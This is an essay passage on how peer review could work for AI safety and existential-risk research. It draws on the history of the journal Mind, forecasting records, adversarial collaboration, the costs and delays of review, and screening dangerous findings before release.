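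Futerman's doubt applies to the whole question more than to its parts. Virologists know how diseases spread, and machine-learning researchers know how training can go wrong, so an editor could send each premise of an argument like Carlsmith's to someone who knows its subject. But nobody would be clearly qualified to judge whether the premises together imply a catastrophe, and that step is often the most speculative.

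Halstead preferred an approach close to Open Philanthropy's, which had paid experts to review its reports. He would trust one of those reports over the median peer-reviewed study, though he thought the median study better than a typical forum post. Because so little of the work on AI risk was peer-reviewed, he thought more peer review would be highly valuable, and that commissioning more reports and publishing the reviews would probably be even more valuable.

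### *Mind* under Moore and Ryle

Philosophy journals have always reviewed claims that no experiment can settle, and their history gives some idea of how one school of thought can take over a journal. *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* (Katzav and Vaesen, 2017) examines *Mind*, a leading British journal, under G. E. Moore, who edited it from 1921, and Gilbert Ryle, who took over in 1948 and stayed until the early 1970s. Each decided almost alone what to publish.

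In Moore's first years, *Mind* printed work from all the main approaches in Britain. These included idealism, which holds that reality is fundamentally something like a mind, and philosophical psychology, which analyses mental life to tackle philosophical problems. Moore had helped to found a rival approach, analytic philosophy, which emphasises the analysis of logic and language.

The journal's contents changed around 1925. Katzav and Vaesen found that from 1926 until at least 1940 it published only three full-length papers in favour of absolute idealism, which treats reality as a single whole, and none in favour of the form of idealism that treats reality as a community of minds. It published at least twelve papers in philosophical psychology in the four years from 1920, but only eight in the fourteen years from 1926. Idealists continued to publish in other British journals, such as *Philosophy*,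 and remained productive into the 1950s.

In an older account, the philosopher Geoffrey Warnock says that idealism lost an open debate in the 1930s. Katzav and Vaesen reply that no such debate took place in *Mind*. The journal printed criticism of idealists but very few replies to it. In 1935, Ryle attacked R. G. Collingwood's treatment of an argument for God's existence. Collingwood answered in a private letter and wrote that no editor would consider publishing the reply.

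As editor, Ryle published less history of philosophy and rarely printed articles much longer than twenty pages, whereas Moore had run long ones in instalments. A length limit favours philosophers who take on one small problem at a time over those who build systems, even though it looks neutral. Reviewers of AI safety papers could have a similar effect if they always asked for a theorem or an experiment. The Alignment Journal at least states its technical scope, so researchers doing other work know to submit elsewhere.

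This history shows that a journal can stop publishing an active school of thought without refuting it. Editorial choice is a likely cause, because the change was sudden and Moore had sole control. But Katzav and Vaesen count published papers, and nobody knows how many idealist papers *Mind* received. Once a few idealists had noticed the change, others may have sent their work elsewhere, which could explain part of the decline. Katzav and Vaesen don't claim that Moore and Ryle were the main reason British philosophy changed.

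The case is also better evidence about editors than about referees, since Moore and Ryle hardly used referees. Outside referees might have restrained them, though Katzav and Vaesen doubt it, because editors still choose the referees and have the final say. We cannot tell from this history whether philosophy lost anything true. Idealism may have been mistaken, and the editors may have saved readers' time, but nobody could have shown this at the time, or can now.

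Katzav and Vaesen argue from that uncertainty. Philosophers still disagree about nearly every substantive question, and they have no agreed evidence that any of their methods reliably leads to the answers. Journals therefore have no good reason to prefer one method, and they have a moral reason not to, because journal articles help decide who gets publicly funded jobs. But the philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that an established discipline deserves a presumption of expertise, because research would stop if people had to prove their competence first. Katzav and Vaesen answer that society can let philosophers carry on without presuming that their methods work. A field as young as existential risk research has even less claim to Williamson's presumption.

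They propose editorial boards with members from several schools, and referees who judge each paper by the standards of its own approach. They also propose that leading journals reject about 60 percent of submissions. Philosophy journals in a 2013 survey rejected 88 percent on average. Reviewers would still look for novelty and significance. These changes would protect minority schools, but readers would learn less from a paper's acceptance and have more to read. A mixed board also may not protect every minority. In the discussion of the pluralism statement, one commenter described how the louder dissenters at a Cambridge research centre had crowded out quieter ones.

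### Forecasts that come due

Some claims cannot be tested now but can be tested later. A prediction that an AI system will pass a named test by the end of next year is as uncertain today as one about 2070, but its outcome will be known in thirteen months. For such claims, a record of past forecasts can replace a referee's opinion.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave the system an 80 percent chance of passing the test scores 0.04 if it passes and 0.64 if it fails. Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. After a hundred questions, readers can see who forecasts well and whether the things a forecaster calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. Anonymous outsiders and famous professors are scored the same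 way, while no journal can promise to judge their papers by the same standard.

The record is a weaker guide to distant or unprecedented events. Carlsmith's hesitation about the superforecasters was reasonable, because there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects or to questions decades ahead. Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists gave a 12 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave about 2 percent. If a reader starts out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right, and no such catastrophe happens by 2100, the reader should then think it 53 percent likely that the superforecasters were right. By 2030, that probability would have risen only from 50 to 50.1 percent.

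The participants argued with each other during the tournament but still disagreed widely at the end, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes as strange. With so little feedback from outcomes, a group of careful people, including reviewers, can stay wrong for a long time.

Forecasts are more useful for testing the steps of an argument. A researcher who thinks AI systems will learn to deceive their trainers can predict what a particular experiment will find next year. If the prediction fails, the larger argument loses some support. A reviewer who can't judge the conclusion can ask for such predictions and object when an author's theory seems to fit every possible result.

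### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one between people concerned about AI risk and people sceptical of it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups were waiting for different evidence. The concerned group's most important questions were mainly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

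An invented example shows why this makes agreement difficult. A sceptic puts the risk at 1 percent and would raise it to 6 percent after a clear demonstration of harmful power-seeking. A concerned researcher puts it at 25 percent and would raise it only to 26, because she already expects the demonstration. If it happens, their estimates will still differ by 20 points, down from 24.

The questions people discuss most, about AI's near-term economic effects and many of its capabilities, turned out to matter little to either group. Someone could therefore have an excellent record of forecasting AI progress without giving either group much reason to change its mind about catastrophe. The groups also disagreed less about longer periods, so part of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

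One advantage of adversarial collaboration over ordinary review, for claims that can't yet be tested, is that neither school decides alone what counts as good evidence. But it takes both sides a lot of time, and it doesn't replace a line-by-line reading of a report, because the participants may miss a gap in the argument or a change in a definition that a good referee would catch.

An editor could combine these methods by asking authors to attach dated predictions to an argument that cannot yet be tested, and asking reviewers to assign their own probabilities to those predictions before seeing the authors' probabilities. After a few years the editor would know which reviewers forecast the near future well. Those who did badly might still be right about 2070, but the editor would have some evidence about their judgment that was not available before.

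## What review costs, and how its functions are weighed

Every kind of review, from a referee's report to a panel of forecasters, takes time that experts could have spent on their own research. It also makes authors wait. The lost research time and the delay both matter when a field decides which functions of review it wants.

### Hours and money

Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimate that journal reviewers worked about 130 million hours in 2020. They took 4.7 million articles from a database of that year's publications and assumed that journals accept 55 percent of the papers they send to reviewers. They also assumed three reviews over two rounds for each accepted paper and two reviews for each rejected one, for a total of 21.8 million reviews. At six hours per review, that is about 28 hours for every published article, or the full-time work of some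 65,000 people. At academic salaries, the American share of this time was worth $1.5 billion.

The number of articles is the only figure in this calculation that was counted. The six hours come from surveys in which reviewers said a review typically took them between five and eight and a half hours. Another survey, *Scientific sinkhole*, reported a median of four hours for a first review and two for a second look, which would lower the total to about 78 million hours. But a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest reviewers take, and a few spend days on a paper, so the true total could be well above that.

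Conferences add to this. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that NeurIPS 2026 needed about 92,000 reviews and 184,000 hours, three quarters of them spent on papers it rejected. At the $69 an hour that the 2021 estimate uses for American academics, the 184,000 hours were worth almost $13 million. This assumes only two hours per review, and the cost would double if reviewers took four. Authors can still use the reports on rejected papers, but the next conference usually starts again with new reviewers. If journals passed on their reports and each article needed one fewer review, reviewers would save about 28 million hours a year.

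Editors also spend more time looking for reviewers. Silverchair, which sells software for managing submissions, reports that editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations for each review they receive, nearly twice as many as in 2018. The number of available reviewers grew by 54 percent over roughly the same period, but reviewers now accept a much smaller share of invitations.

AI reviews are cheap by comparison. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the pay-per-use systems cost between $0.34 and $2.41 per paper. Checking their objections costs much more. If a system raises five objections and an expert spends ten minutes checking each, the expert's time is worth nearly $60.

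### How long authors wait

Estimates of delay differ partly because they are measured from different starting points. Most count from submission to the journal that eventually accepted the paper, which leaves out the months that earlier journals took to reject it. *The true latency of biomedical research papers* (Manganaro, 2024) avoids this by matching 129,769 preprints to their published versions. The median wait was 199 days. *Publishing Fast or Slow* (Petrou, 2024) compares a fast field with a slow one, as does *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013). *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2022) covers only leading journals.

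| Field | Typical wait | Period measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 139 days | Preprint to publication | Manganaro |
| Radiology and imaging | 238 days | Preprint to publication | Manganaro |
| Biochemistry | About 2 months | Submission to acceptance | Petrou |
| Economics | About 7 months | Submission to acceptance | Petrou |
| Chemistry | 9 months | Submission to publication | Björk and Solomon |
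| Business and economics | 18 months | Submission to publication | Björk and Solomon |
| *Nature* and *PNAS* | 6 months | Submission to acceptance | Hadavand and colleagues |
| Leading politics and psychology journals | Just over a year | Submission to acceptance | Hadavand and colleagues |
| Leading economics journals | More than 2 years | Submission to acceptance | Hadavand and colleagues |

Journals often advertise their time to a first decision, a more flattering number that includes papers editors reject without review. According to the Royal Society's *Publishing times*, its journals took a median of 12 to 33 days to reach a first decision in 2025, but 140 to 258 days to publish a paper online.

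Part of the delay comes from authors revising their papers. In three leading economics journals, papers with a typical wait spent about ten months with the journal and ten with their authors. The slowest tenth spent 18 months with the journal and 26 with their authors. Some of that revision is useful work that a faster journal would also require.

### What preprints solve

A preprint lets other researchers read and use a result at once, which avoids most of the harm that delay does to specialists. Researchers must still wait for certification, however. Hadavand and colleagues point out that young economists need acceptances to get permanent jobs, and that journalists often ask whether a study has passed review. An invitation to revise counts for little, because many do not lead to publication in a top journal. Universities could give preprints more weight. Aczel and colleagues (2025) say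 economists already consider working papers in promotion decisions.

Many preprints also get no comments, according to the same 2025 paper, and each becomes harder to notice as researchers post more of them. Preprints also don't save reviewers time if authors still send the papers to journals. An AI safety researcher who posts a preprint can influence colleagues almost immediately, but may wait a year for a peer-reviewed publication to show a hiring committee.

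### When review repays the time

Whether review saves more time than it takes depends heavily on how many people read the paper. Suppose papers have an average of 2.5 reviewers, who spend eight hours each, so reviewing one takes 20 hours. If 100 people would each spend two hours reading it, that is 200 hours of reading. Review then saves as much time as it takes if it cuts their reading by a tenth, or an average of 12 minutes each. It might do so by clearing up a confusing argument, or by keeping some people from reading a bad paper at all.

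In general, if N people would read the paper for t hours each, and reviewing takes H hours, the share of reading time that review must save is

s = H / (N × t)

| Readers | Total reading time | Share that review must save |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 hours | 100% |
| 20 | 40 hours | 50% |
| 100 | 200 hours | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 hours | 1% |

If a paper has ten readers, review would have to save every minute they would have spent on it. If one journal rejects the paper after review and another accepts it, the time spent on review doubles, and even with 100 readers, review would have to save each of them 24 minutes.

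The number of readers alone is a poor guide to which papers need checking, however, because some readers act on what they read. Suppose one of the ten readers plans to spend 400 hours building on the result. A 5 percent chance that reviewers find a fatal flaw first then saves an expected 20 hours, enough to make up for all the time spent on review. A paper on how to keep a dangerous AI system under control might have ten readers, one of whom decides whether a company relies on the method.

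It is still useful for deciding when to review. Suppose that ten of 100 papers will have 200 readers each, the other ninety will have ten each, and review saves a tenth of the reading time. Reviewing all 100 takes 2,000 hours and saves 580. Reviewing only the ten popular papers takes 200 hours and saves 400. An editor can't identify those ten in advance, but an archive that publishes first can wait until 50 people have read a paper before asking for reviews. Reviewing would then take 200 hours and save 300. The first 50 readers of each paper would get no help, and nobody would check an obscure paper that a company relies on.

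The Alignment Journal's founders would pay reviewers about $3,000 per paper, which looks small next to the $50,000 to $200,000 they say a typical American paper costs. For 20 hours of work, $3,000 is $150 an hour, about twice the average academic wage in the 2021 estimate. If reviewers stopped one other team from spending $100,000 on a mistaken idea, the savings would cover their pay for 33 papers.

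But a journal also pays for reviews of papers it rejects. If it accepts one in four of the papers it reviews, it spends $12,000 on reviewers for each one it publishes, or 6 to 24 percent of what the research cost. A field also can't quickly gain more experts by spending money. In a small field, an hour of a good reviewer's time may be worth far more than the reviewer's hourly pay, because only a few people could do the research the reviewer puts aside.

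### Functions that conflict

Heesen and Bright wanted to avoid weighing the functions of review against one another by showing that abolishing prepublication review would serve every function at least as well as keeping it. This is difficult to show when improving one function makes another worse.

Strict filtering can keep out unusual ideas. Suppose a conference accepts papers with an average score of at least 7 out of 10. A conventional paper that gets 7, 7 and 7 is accepted, while an unusual one that gets 10, 8 and 2 is rejected. The conference could accept any paper that gets a 10, but it would then also accept more papers that had fooled one reviewer. Wang and colleagues note that competition for places may make the people who decide more cautious about uncertain work. They propose that a reviewer's criticism should count toward a decision only after someone else has checked that it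 is clear and well supported. This would protect unusual papers from careless objections, but it would take more of reviewers' time.

Confidential reviews help the author and editor more than they help readers. Reviewers may speak more frankly in private, but readers never learn of the many valid points that don't make it into the published paper. Aczel and colleagues describe a systematic review of 22 randomised trials in which open review markedly reduced the rejection rate. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers were gentler because authors or readers would see what they wrote, or whether they dropped unfair objections that they would have been embarrassed to make in public.

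Journals could speed up review without giving up careful reading by cutting idle time, for example by not waiting for reviewers who are very late. Hadavand and colleagues found that economics papers that went through more rounds of revision later received more citations. Among papers with the same number of rounds, those that took longer were not cited more. The extra rounds may have improved the papers, or editors may have been more patient with papers they already thought important. Either way, there is no sign that the waiting itself did any good.

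Petrou offers further evidence that much of the delay is avoidable. Equally selective journals in the same field differ widely in speed, and outside the top 5 percent, more selective journals are generally no slower than others. Poor workflows and too few staff explain part of the difference. But in randomised trials, most measures that improved reviewers' reports also slowed review, and the improvements were small.

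A journal's prestige can conflict with its openness to newcomers. A venue short of reviewers may favour authors with a publication record, since this looks like an easy way to keep standards high. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, authors who had already had a paper accepted were on average only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than the rest, because their earlier papers had gone through the same noisy review. A rule admitting only papers with at least one such author kept out a tenth of the best papers without improving the selection. The newest authors were 29 percent of the field but led 68 percent of the papers this rule blocked.

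However, newcomers also have the most to gain from a journal's prestige. If the journal accepted nearly everyone to be open, its name would no longer bring them readers.

### Judging proposals and judging results

*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it* (2021), by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, who later wrote the model of author screening, examines how the timing of review affects which questions researchers choose to study. A funding panel judges a project by what it expects to learn, whereas a journal judges the finished result. A researcher who plans to publish in a journal can therefore pursue a project that colleagues doubt, expecting the result to persuade them.

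Suppose reviewers value research by how far it shifts the field's opinion. Most of the field thinks a bold hypothesis has a 10 percent chance of being true, but one researcher has noticed something that makes her think it is 80 percent likely. An experiment that settles the question will move opinion by 90 points, from 10 percent to 100, if the hypothesis is true, and by 10 points if it is false. She could instead study a safe question on which everyone puts the odds at 50 percent, where either answer would move opinion by 50 points.

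| Project | Shift the panel expects | Shift the researcher expects |
|---|---|---|
| Bold hypothesis | 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 points | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 points |
| Safe question | 50 points | 50 points |

A grant panel that shares the field's opinion will fund cautious projects, while a researcher who expects a journal to judge the finished work will prefer bold ones. Most researchers need a grant before they can get results, so they have to find projects that satisfy both grant and journal reviewers. A field that funds proposals but offers little recognition for finished work will tend to get more cautious research.

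Rewarding surprise also has a drawback, because surprising results are more often wrong. Suppose, as people in the field believe, that one in ten bold hypotheses is true, and that experiments give positive results for 80 percent of the true hypotheses and 5 percent of the false ones. About 36 percent of the positive results will then be false. A journal that favours bold findings therefore needs reviewers who are good at finding errors.

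Finished research has an advantage over a proposal because its results can change a sceptic's mind. Much work on existential risk has little of this advantage. An essay arguing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, for example, has no such results, so reviewers have to compare its conclusion with what they already believed, much as a funding panel does with a proposal.

### Screening before release

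Nearly all the functions of review can wait until after publication, though delaying them has some drawbacks. Screening for dangerous information must happen before publication, because nobody can recall a method once people have copied it.

Biology journals have dealt with this problem for more than twenty years. In 2003, the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and other journals issued a joint statement on research that terrorists might misuse. They agreed that if an editor concluded that publishing a paper would do more harm than good, its authors should change it or the journal should not publish it.

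The best-known test came in 2011, when two teams submitted papers on altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US government advisory board recommended that *Nature* and *Science* leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. After reading revised versions, the board changed its mind in March 2012, and the journals published the papers in full that year. The delay gave security specialists time to consider the risk, which the journals' ordinary referees may not have been qualified to judge. But the board's review began only after the teams had finished the experiments and one of their leaders had described the findings at a conference.

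AI companies faced a similar decision in 2026. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

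The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend the research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies did not agree to stop, saying that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. If that is right, secrecy can delay adversaries but not stop them. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the middle of 2027, and the argument for withholding the methods will weaken as others do the same.

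Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other cryptographers could learn from both without putting anyone's data at risk.

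Secrecy weakens the other functions of review. Outside cryptographers can't check the December findings, correct them or judge how serious they are. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, while the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Both statements can be true, but readers can't verify either one.

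These cases limit the argument for publishing before review, because under Heesen and Bright's proposal authors decide alone when to release their work. If ten teams independently find the same dangerous method, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will publish it. Journals don't fully solve this problem, since a rejected author can still post the paper online.

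The limit is narrow, though. Screeners need to judge only whether a paper could help someone do serious harm, which they can usually do without deciding whether it is original or important. The preprint server bioRxiv already screens new papers for risks to health and biosecurity without refereeing them. Spending ten minutes screening each NeurIPS submission for danger would take about 5,100 hours, less than 3 percent of the time that reviewing takes. Most papers could then go online the same day, and specialists would consider only the few that caused concern.

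Ordinary prepublication review can even spread dangerous information, because each referee is another person who sees the manuscript. More than half of the reviewers in Silverchair's survey use AI for reviewing, so some referees may also paste the manuscript into an outside company's chatbot. A journal that requires a preprint, as the Alignment Journal does, can screen a paper only after its release. Authors and their employers are better placed to screen the work because they see it first. But a company may be tempted to call a finding dangerous when it is merely embarrassing, so somebody outside the company should be able to question the decision.

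### Six arrangements compared

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence for each arrangement, and a well-run example can do better than its rating. "Commissioned public review" means reviews that a funder or research group pays for and publishes, as Open Philanthropy did for Carlsmith's report.

| Arrangement | Certification | Filtering | Error correction | Signalling to outsiders | Career credit | Screening for danger |
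|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential journal | Strong | Good at rejecting weak papers, poor at ranking the rest | Some, mostly hidden from readers | Strong once the journal is known | Strong | Possible if there is no preprint |
| Conference | Strong | Much the same as a journal | Some, with little time for revision | Moderate | Strong in machine learning | Possible if there is no preprint, but rushed |
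| Open postpublication review | Weak or late | Good for papers that attract readers | Strong for popular papers, weak for the rest | Weak | Weak so far | None without a separate check |
| Commissioned public review | None | Weak | Strong, but authors may ignore it | Moderate, for people who read the reviews | Weak | Possible if reviewers see the work before release |
| Forum | None | Fast, but favours known authors | Fast and uneven | Weak | Weak | None |
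| Review inside a company | None that outsiders can check | Only for the company's own work | Potentially strong, with full access to models and data | Depends on trust in the company | Weak | Strong, but the company judges itself |
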